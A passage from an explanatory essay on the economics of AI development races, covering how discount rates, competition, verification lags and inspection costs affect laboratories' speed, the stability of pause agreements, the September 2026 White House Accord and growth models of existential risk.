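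Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in these terms in 2025, but by July 2026 they were also discussing other explanations. One is that good news about AI makes shareholders richer, and rich people save much of their gains. Another is that the news makes bondholders fear for their wages and so save more. A third is that faster growth makes government debt safer, though the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. The study does not show which explanation is right, but it gives no sign that progress in AI has made bond investors less willing to save.

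### Why interest rates may not reflect beliefs about AI

An investor who correctly predicts extinction cannot profit from it, because nobody will be left to pay or collect. The theory does not require such a payment, since people who expect to die can spend their money sooner. But this has only a weak effect on prices. Anyone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end will be in serious trouble if it doesn't, and a small group of frightened people spending their savings will barely move the market for American government debt. Frightened investors could also bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings.

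Uncertainty about AI can also hold interest rates down, because people who do not know whether it will make them richer or poorer save as a precaution. The formula accounts for this by subtracting half of gamma squared times the variance of growth. If gamma is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the real rate falls by 2 points, which cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model with heavy precautionary saving, in which an AI boom raises interest rates only moderately, but the model leaves out the possibility of catastrophe.

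A rise in interest rates also would not prove that investors expect transformative AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up by competing for savings, and they need only expect a profit. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that the surge in data-centre investment is pushing rates up, but that weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now.

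### What higher rates would do to the race

If expectations about AI did push interest rates up, they would make the race more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years. Raising the interest rate from 5 to 10 per cent increases the yearly payment by 14 per cent, from $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion. If the loan is for buildings and power plants and is repaid over 20 years, the same rate rise increases the payment by 46 per cent.

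Higher rates also reduce the present value of future profits. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could therefore either raise or lower share prices. If a company's profits grow at the same rate g as the economy, its value as a multiple of this year's profit is

1 / (rho + (gamma - 1) × g)

If pure time preference is 1 per cent and gamma is 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent lowers that multiple from 33 to 9. An AI laboratory might still gain, because its profits could grow much faster than the economy, but it would have more trouble raising money for projects that take decades to pay off.

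Higher interest rates could slow the construction of computing power, because a laboratory that still needs to build data centres faces higher costs and may build fewer of them. They could also shorten the safety testing of models that are almost ready. A laboratory that already has the computers and a nearly finished model has more reason to launch at once, because a higher cost of capital makes each month of delay more expensive.

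## How much of a race's speed comes from discounting

A laboratory may hurry because its cost of capital is high or because a rival could get ahead while it waits. Gan's model of a race includes both reasons in one formula, so we can use it to work out how much of the speed comes from impatience and how much from competition.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research, which means building stronger models. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything all three hope to gain. Otherwise, each laboratory ends up with a business of equal value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times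 as much as one of those businesses.

The laboratory that arrives first is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^k. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the fall in cumulative risk if the laboratories slow down just enough to finish a month later. At the racing pace V is 0.083, so a month's delay lowers cumulative risk from 1.39 to 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

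A month of delay is worth this much because a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system by 64 per cent. Without that progress, V would be negative. V shrinks as the laboratories slow down, because earlier delays have already removed most of the danger. When the takeoff lasts 55 months, V is 0.75 per cent.

Slowing the takeoff requires a very large cut in research, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months.

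### The racing hurdle

Under a common rule, all three laboratories use the same research share, chosen to maximise their total payoff. A month's delay then costs them only r, the monthly discount rate, because everything they stand to gain comes a month later and nobody's odds of the prize change. They should keep slowing down as long as

V > r

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the danger. With N laboratories, cumulative risk falls by V/N. The laboratory still loses r by finishing later, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. If w is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is half in this case, the lower chance reduces the value of the laboratory's stake by k × (N - 1) × w / N, or 2.5 per cent. So the laboratory slows down only if

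V/N > r + k × (N - 1) × w / N

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must have before a racing laboratory will accept the delay:

V > N × r + k × (N - 1) × w

Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 0.25 per cent a month, or 3 per cent a year. The hurdle is then 8.25 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 points arise because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two.

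These hurdles lead to very different speeds. Racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they use 0.06 per cent, which is close to a pause, take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the risk is 47 per cent.

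Racing multiplies the effect of impatience on the hurdle by the number of laboratories, because each laboratory bears the whole loss from its own delay while two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals. Raising r from 0.25 to 1 per cent a month adds 0.75 points to the hurdle under a common rule and 2.25 points in a race. With k unchanged, the racing hurdle becomes 10.5 per cent, about the same as if a fourth laboratory had joined. The laboratories then devote all the computing power they can to research, finish in under 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk. Under a common rule, the same increase in r shortens the takeoff from 69 to about 51 months and raises the risk from 6 to about 15 per cent.

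The multiplier depends on how the model divides the danger among laboratories. Gan assumes that the total is fixed and that each laboratory carries an equal share, so a fourth laboratory would raise the multiplier to four. If each laboratory instead carried the same amount of danger regardless of how many laboratories there were, the multiplier would stay at three.

### A race between patient laboratories

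Without discounting (r = 0), the racing hurdle is still 7.5 per cent, and the laboratories finish in 20 months instead of 18. Halving the strength of the contest has a much larger effect, lengthening the takeoff to 29 months and cutting the risk to 49 per cent.

Gan also refits the model to a lower risk, 25 per cent at full speed. The table shows what happens in each case when one force is removed and the others stay the same. Gan does not report the results without discounting, but they follow from the model's formulas.

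| | Takeoff if full-speed risk is 75% | Risk | Takeoff if full-speed risk is 25% | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 25% |
| Racing without discounting | 20 months | 70% | 29 months | 13% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the harm it does | 37 months | 33% | 37 months | 8% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% | 33 months | 10% |
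| Common rule | 69 months | 6% | 48 months | 4% |

Impatience therefore explains little of the race's speed when the danger is high, but a good deal when it is lower. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, V at the racing pace is only 1.7 per cent. Delay reduces the risk by less than it does when the danger is high, so a small loss from waiting is enough to discourage it. Perfectly patient laboratories would take 11 months longer and face about half the risk.

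Under a common rule, discounting matters more than anything else. It is the only reason in the model not to wait, so without it the laboratories would keep slowing down forever for smaller and smaller gains in safety.

The contributions of the different forces can't simply be added, because each laboratory's disregard for its rivals multiplies the effect of the prize as well as that of its impatience. The contest raises a laboratory's own loss from a month's delay by 2.5 points, which this disregard multiplies to the 7.5 points in the hurdle. When the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the laboratories already count all the harm they do closes only the last 39 per cent. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent when the full-speed risk is 25 per cent.

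A policy under which every laboratory published its capability findings immediately would leave impatience as the only reason for speed. Nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would speed up all three equally. Gan shows that they would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not restrict research shares, so it does not change the hurdle.

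### The contest as a remainder

Most of the numbers in the model are assumptions. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gave them "for the sake of example". Gan chose the discount rate, the size of the prize and the share of the danger that comes from systems already in use.

Nobody has measured k, the strength of the contest. Gan inferred it by assuming that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, calculating V at that pace, subtracting three times the discount rate and attributing the rest to the contest. Anything else that makes laboratories hurry, including their leaders' personal motives, would therefore appear in the model as competition.

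The result also depends on the assumed discount rate of 3 per cent a year. With a cost of capital of 15 per cent a year, or 1.25 per cent a month, the contest would need to account for only 4.5 of the 8.25 points, and at 33 per cent a year, none of them.

V at the racing pace is proportional to the cumulative risk at full speed. For each level of danger, we can therefore calculate how impatient laboratories would have to be to race at Gan's assumed pace even if speed did not affect their chance of winning the prize.

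| Risk at full speed | Value of a month at the racing pace | Yearly discount rate needed with three laboratories | With one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 33% | 99% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 17% | 50% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

If the risk is 75 per cent, no ordinary commercial discount rate can explain the race. If it is 25 per cent, a rate of 7 per cent would be enough to explain it, well below the 12.2 per cent that large American companies required in Poterba and Summers's survey. If it is 10 per cent, a laboratory with no rivals would go just as fast at a normal cost of capital.

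A laboratory's speed depends on how much danger it believes there is. In Gan's model, competition must explain most of the speed if laboratories think they are running a 75 per cent risk, but ordinary commercial impatience could explain it if they think the risk is much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If a laboratory's leaders believed those figures, impatience alone would be enough to explain its speed, although the figures are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Gan's calculations cannot show whether competition or impatience is the main cause, because the racing speed is an assumption.

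The model also has technical limits. The laboratories choose their research shares once and cannot respond to one another during the takeoff. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of k makes them spend half their computing power on research. With a 36-month takeoff, the main results hardly change.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In Gan's model, a more dangerous technology makes laboratories more careful if the contest stays the same, because each month of delay prevents more harm. In Tan's model of two players deciding whether to launch AGI, the payoffs are such that a worse catastrophe deters neither player.

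Let A be the value of AGI to whoever launches it first, s the chance that the launch is safe, D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, they are

launching first: s × A - (1 - s) × D - I

coming second: -(1 - s) × D

Tan compares two payoffs that include the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so launching first is better whenever s × A is greater than I. The discount rate does not affect this condition either, because the players receive both payoffs at the same moment.

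Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion, a launch has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $100 trillion, and launching costs $0.1 trillion. Launching first is worth minus $12.1 trillion, while coming second is worth minus $20 trillion. Each player prefers to launch, although both would be better off if neither did.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which players launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from about $0.1 trillion to $25 trillion. A worse catastrophe widens the region. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the upper limit to $50 trillion and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

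All this rests on the assumption that the rival is certain to launch. Suppose instead that the chance of this is q. Waiting is then worth -q × (1 - s) × D, and launching is better only if

s × A - I > (1 - q) × (1 - s) × D

The loss from a catastrophe affects a player's choice unless the player is certain that its rival will launch (q = 1). In the example, a player should launch only if it thinks its rival is at least 61 per cent likely to launch. If the loss were twice as large, the figure would rise to 80 per cent. Greater danger therefore does deter a player who thinks its rival might hold back.

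Patience would also matter if the rival's launch were some way off. A launch in the suicide region has a negative expected value, and an impatient player prefers a later loss to an earlier one, so impatience would favour delay, at least until the rival was nearly ready. Tan's model shows that players can race without being impatient, but it does not rule out that impatience affects a race.

Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the players choose before the race begins, and both can hold back if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. The assumption seems reasonable for a laboratory that knows its rival will launch next week, but it is much less convincing for companies that are years from AGI and can watch one another.

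When firms can respond to each other, a large shared danger can restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and find that a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. Patience helps restrain the firms only if the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety research, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the danger does not depend on that lead, the discount rate does not affect whether racing or restraint can last.

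The catastrophe also does not cancel out when the players are not equally safe. If a player in the example thinks its rival's launch would have only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, coming second is worth minus $30 trillion, and the player has even more reason to go first. If it thinks the rival's launch would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, coming second is worth minus $10 trillion, and it should let the rival win. Laboratories seldom seem to think their rivals are safer than themselves. Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up, because each player would be more eager to keep the technology from a less careful rival. But a disaster that made each player expect more restraint from the other would lower q, and could slow the race.

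Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is to require whoever launches to put up a deposit, which it forfeits if the launch is unsafe or lacks a safety certificate. To give the launcher the right incentive, the deposit would have to be twice the loss to each player, or $200 trillion in the example. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the player who came second would need to receive 49.9 per cent of it, which would remove almost all of the incentive to race.

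### Discount rates in patent races

Economists have long studied races for a prize, mostly a patent, and have found that patient firms race too. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that a patent race between very patient firms is equivalent to a simple contest in which each firm's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. *Distributional Competition* (2026) proves, for a model of this kind, that competing firms make breakthroughs earlier than a planner acting for all of them would choose.

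The effect of the discount rate itself is less clear. In Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, two firms spend money on research until one of them makes a discovery. In the simplest version, each firm's effort is proportional to

value of the prize - value of still being in the race

The second term is what a firm gives up when the race ends. This includes a prize that may be years away, so a higher discount rate lowers the term. Impatient firms therefore work harder if the prize itself stays the same.

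In Doraszelski's main example, competition roughly halves the time to the discovery, while a large change in the discount rate alters it by a few months. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the race takes three years on average, compared with 5.9 years if the two firms colluded. The same equations give 3.3 years for the race with no discounting and 2.8 years at 15 per cent.

But the prize is the present value of future profits, so it shrinks as the discount rate rises. Suppose it consists of equal profits for 20 years after the discovery. Raising the rate from 5 to 15 per cent then halves the prize. Impatience now lengthens the race from three years to 5.2, because the firms have less to win.

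In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), a higher discount rate can raise research effort at some times and lower it at others, even when the prize has a fixed present value.

The effect of discounting also depends on when firms pay for research. Reinganum contrasts models in which firms pay for all their research at the start with models in which they pay as they go and can stop when a rival wins. Impatience slows firms more when they pay everything at the start, because they bear the whole cost before they can win the prize. AI laboratories face both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres in advance but pay for researchers and electricity as they use them.

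How much competition speeds up research depends on how much of the reward the winner can keep. If the loser in Doraszelski's example could copy the discovery at once and earn just as much from it, competing firms would take 6.9 years to make the discovery, compared with 3.9 if they colluded, because each would hold back and hope the other paid for the research. AI laboratories are somewhere between this case and one in which the winner keeps everything, since rivals can imitate a new model but usually need some months.

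Gan's model leaves out how impatience slows a patent race. The laboratories' payoff includes no cost for capability research, so reducing the value of the business and the prize by the same proportion would not change their speed. A higher discount rate can therefore only speed them up in the model, whereas it could also lead real laboratories to build fewer data centres.

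## When patience sustains an agreement to slow down

In Gan's and Tan's models of a race, developers choose once, so nobody can respond to a rival who breaks a promise. Real developers watch one another for years. One that promises to slow down and then secretly speeds up may gain an advantage, but its rivals can answer by racing too. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again. Game theorists have worked out how patient the players must be before fear of retaliation will keep them to an agreement.

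### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose two rivals decide in every period whether to hold back or race. Each gets R if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it gets T, and the one that holds back gets the worst payoff. T is more than R, and R is more than P. If they play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get P.

If play continues indefinitely, each can follow a simple rule: hold back until the other cheats, then race for ever. Suppose it takes L periods to notice cheating, and let d be the weight a player puts on the next period compared with this one. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 - d), so

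holding back is worth R / (1 - d)

cheating is worth [T × (1 - d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 - d)

The cheat gets T until the rival notices and P ever after. Holding back is at least as good if

d^L ≥ (T - R) / (T - P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each period before the rival notices. The bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls afterwards. If T is 3, R is 2 and P is 1, the threshold is one half. If T is 11, cheating is much more tempting and the threshold is 0.9. With continuous compounding, d^L is e^(-rL), which gives the longest lag that an agreement can survive:

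| Effective discount rate | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| 50% a year | 17 months | 2.5 months |

The discount rate is "effective" because it covers every reason to doubt that later periods will come, including any danger the agreement does not remove. Nobody could hide a frontier AI programme for 14 years, so even fairly impatient rivals could keep an agreement if the temptation to break it were modest. But patience only makes restraint possible, because if each rival expects the other to race, both will race however patient they are.

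### Why AI may weaken the condition

The condition assumes that retaliation still works when it comes. A secret head start in AI might instead give the cheat a lead so decisive that nobody can punish it. Suppose a cheat has a yearly chance z of gaining such a lead, and then gets T for ever. The condition becomes

e^(-(r + z)L) ≥ (T - R) / (T - P)

so the chance of a decisive lead works exactly like extra discounting. If z is 60 per cent a year, or 5 per cent a month, and the threshold is one half, the longest tolerable lag falls from 13.9 years to 13 months for a rival that discounts at 5 per cent. For one that discounts at 50 per cent, it falls from 17 months to about eight. Being ten times as patient now buys only five extra months, so fast detection matters much more than patience.

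Leaders may also expect to be out of office before any punishment arrives. For a leader who has H months left and ignores everything afterwards, (H - L)/H replaces d^L. If the threshold is one half and cheating takes six months to notice (L = 6), cheating becomes the better choice once the leader has less than a year left. A rival who foresees this has reason to cheat first, and in theory a known final date can make the whole agreement collapse. Trump has a known final date, but Xi does not. The problem is probably smaller in practice than in theory, because a treaty also binds a country's later leaders and most presidents care what their successors inherit.

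### Patient rivals bargain harder

In a 1998 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that patience can make an agreement harder to reach. Rivals have to settle the terms before they can keep the agreement, and those terms may last a long time. The more they care about the future, the more reason they have to hold out for a better deal.

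Suppose two countries can sign either of two agreements, each favouring a different country. The favoured country would get 2.5 a year and the other 1.5, and both get 1 a year until they agree. Each holds out for the version it prefers until one gives in. A country that holds out forgoes 0.5 a year compared with giving in, but may win an extra 1 a year for ever. In equilibrium, the average wait is 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate both countries use. That is two years at 50 per cent and 20 years at 5 per cent. Patient countries may therefore take decades to reach an agreement that they could easily keep.

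Fearon's point is weaker when delay is dangerous. If racing carries a 5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, the average wait in the example falls from 20 years to five for the patient countries, and from two years to 18 months for the impatient ones. The patient countries' wait shortens more because they have more to lose from a catastrophe.

### Companies that share a danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two companies' payoffs include the risk of disaster. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither company gets ahead of it, but once one does, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

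Let a be the yearly rate at which a company's full-speed progress raises its own profits, and b the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If the hazard rate is the same however far ahead of safety the leading company is, there are two cut-offs:

lower cut-off = (1 - g) × (a - b)

upper cut-off = (1 - g) × a

Suppose safety research moves at half speed, a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent. If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, permanent pacing cannot last, because both companies would earn more if both raced. Above 10 per cent, endless racing cannot last, because a company would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

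In the middle range, the threat of retaliation can sustain pacing. Both companies keep to the safe speed until one departs from it, and then both race forever. The discount rate does not appear in either cut-off because each company sees its rival's speed at once. In the repeated-game condition, L is therefore zero and d^L is 1, so any degree of patience is enough.

Patience matters again when companies can hide what they have built. In a second version of the model, an internal model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag. A cheat can build a lead throughout that time. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag that pacing can survive in the example:

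| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | r = 11% | r = 15% | r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 7% | 7.4 years | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 8% | 12.8 years | 8.2 years | 4.3 years |

These lags are long because the example describes a slow-moving industry. If every rate in it were ten times as high, the 4.7-year lag would shrink to under six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside them and report on unreleased models.

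Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, makes stopping irreversible. They find that if each company sees at once when the other stops, competition carries both further than a monopolist would go, but only up to a limit. That limit depends on how fast profits and danger grow, not on the discount rate. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, there is no limit. A company that stops then falls behind its rival while remaining exposed to the danger, so both may go on until disaster strikes.

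Trust matters as well as speed of detection, because a company might suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In one version of the model, both companies would like to stop immediately if the other did. They race until disaster if they have little trust in each other, but may stop at once or never if they have moderate trust. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see. Monitoring helps only once it is fast enough to remove that temptation.

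### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Countries might slow down without the threat of retaliation if they feared losing control of AI enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control, C, on the same scale.

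They find four possible situations. When C is low and the states are nearly level, both race. When C is very high, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, there may be a trust problem, in which each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, or the leader may pause while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

Whether two countries keep a joint pause can depend on how patient they are. Suppose they are equal, each would have an even chance of winning if both paused, and the loser would get nothing. A country that raced alone would win unless catastrophe struck, which has a 15 per cent chance. If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is a loss of C, racing alone is worth 0.85 - 0.15 × C and pausing is worth 0.5, so each prefers to pause with the other if C is above 2.3. Suppose also that winning is worth as much each year as survival, but the advantage lasts only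 20 years. C is then 5.5 at a discount rate of 1 per cent, so both would keep a joint pause, but only 1.6 at 5 per cent, so each would break it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as high, citing scientists' open letters and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. They concede that a moratorium has little room at present. Letters and polls are indirect evidence of what governments think, and governments that share the fear might still doubt that a rival would keep its word.

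### An agreement with a clock

Checking that a rival is keeping an agreement costs money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much verification a pause between two countries would need. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

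Both countries would gain a lot from a pause. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. A joint 12-month pause with continued safety research cuts it to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 per cent. But these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its programme. If the other country carries on, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

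Gan's illustrative payoffs for the two countries, in the letters used above, are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1. A country that cheats gets P if inspectors catch it in time and T if they do not, so the chance of timely detection replaces d^L in the condition. The threshold is 0.7/2.2, so inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. At that rate most attempts to cheat would succeed, but the risk of getting caught would still be enough to deter them.

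Inspectors have less and less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on. The pause stops research on stronger models, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can move faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, until they cost more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause.

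| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Equal countries, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

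If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts for nearly all of Gan's three-year pause, because after month 31.8 a cheater could not catch up before the planned restart.

Gan leaves discounting out of the game and notes that including it would require more inspection, because a delayed punishment would hurt a cheater less. But when Gan varies the discount rate and the other inputs one at a time, the growth of computing power and the cost of inspections change the date most. Impatience seems to be a secondary threat to this kind of agreement.

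Racing can also be too dangerous for a threat of retaliation to be believable. If racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race too. The follower knows this, so inspections don't deter cheating. Six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately. These dates depend on invented payoffs and deserve little weight individually, but they show how easily an agreement can fail even when both countries would gain from it.

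### Pacing proposals and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two.

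The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to slow AI development. The first is a temporary pause, during which all computing power serves customers. The second reserves minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The third makes companies use models nine months old for their own AI research. The fourth limits the existential risk each company creates to 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors. If an agreement depends on detecting cheating, the second has an advantage over the fourth, because inspectors can measure computing power but can only estimate risk.

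On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start". Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and it includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

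In Gan's model of three laboratories, more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much further when combined with a common rule on speed. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, Gan finds that all of them would then raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. This would undo part of the gain in safety, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 per cent.

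Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If only one laboratory kept it, the others would slow a little, and the industry would get 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule. In a repeated game, where the others could retaliate, the promise might hold if the companies could see one another's research quickly enough. The accord's auditors could help with that, but the companies have not agreed to publish the audits or promised a speed that an auditor could check.

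### Antitrust law and foreign rivals

Companies that agree on a speed could be breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

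The suit has some basis in economics. Economists use the same repeated-game condition to explain how companies keep prices high without a contract, by watching one another and retaliating against anyone who undercuts. A company's public statement that it would slow down if its rivals did could be a first step towards that kind of understanding, though a company that has only made the statement has not yet held anything back. Gan suggests that the law could treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

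A speed limit set by the government would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law do not have to agree with one another, but it would not bind a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if American laboratories keep to the pace that would be best for them without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes them after about 14 months. If the follower keeps racing, the worldwide risk also depends heavily on the choice of rule. Minimum shares that leave 5 per cent of computing power for capability research cut the risk from 80 to 41 per cent. Gan's versions of the nine-month lag and the monthly risk limit raise it to 87 and 97 per cent respectively, because these rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can draw level.

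The AI Futures Project's longer-term plan therefore includes China. The two governments would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. In most of Gan's examples, the agreement lasts much less than five years, so a five-year pause would need cheap inspections and probably a limit on the growth of computing power.

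The 2026 talks between the United States and China have not come close to producing such an agreement. Axios reported that in September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that this agreement appeared in no written statement. An incident channel could help each side respond faster in an emergency. But neither government has promised to limit the speed of development, so there is nothing yet for the other to verify or punish.

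## Growth models in which acceleration lowers total risk

Agreements to slow AI make sense only if a slower pace is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that slowing technology as a whole usually isn't safer. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He drafted *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019 under Trammell's supervision and revised it in 2020, and the two wrote joint versions in December 2024 and December 2025.

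In these models, faster progress shortens the time people spend at dangerous levels of technology, and the wealth it brings makes them willing to pay more for safety.

### Less time at each level of technology

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. One level may be dangerous because many people can engineer pathogens, and another safer because vaccines are quick to make. To find the cumulative risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over time. If technology advances at a speed of dA/dt, a small advance dA takes a time of dA divided by that speed, so

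cumulative risk = ∫ hazard(A) dt = ∫ hazard(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Passing through every level of technology twice as fast therefore roughly halves the cumulative risk. If a dangerous range of levels carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and takes 40 years to cross, the total chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent. Crossing it in 20 years cuts that to 9.5 per cent.

Faster progress can lower total risk even when it immediately raises the hazard rate. If technology jumps to a more dangerous level, people skip the years they would have spent getting there, and everything that follows happens earlier but lasts no longer. Total risk falls by the amount the skipped years would have contributed.

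Acceleration lowers total risk only if the gain in technology lasts. A boom followed by a slump takes people to a more dangerous level of technology and back, so they avoid none of the risk they would otherwise have faced. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft simulates 40 years of doubled population growth followed by 40 years of none, which leaves the economy's long-run path unchanged. In the simulation, the boom lowers humanity's chance of long-term survival by 0.17 percentage points.

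### Why permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe

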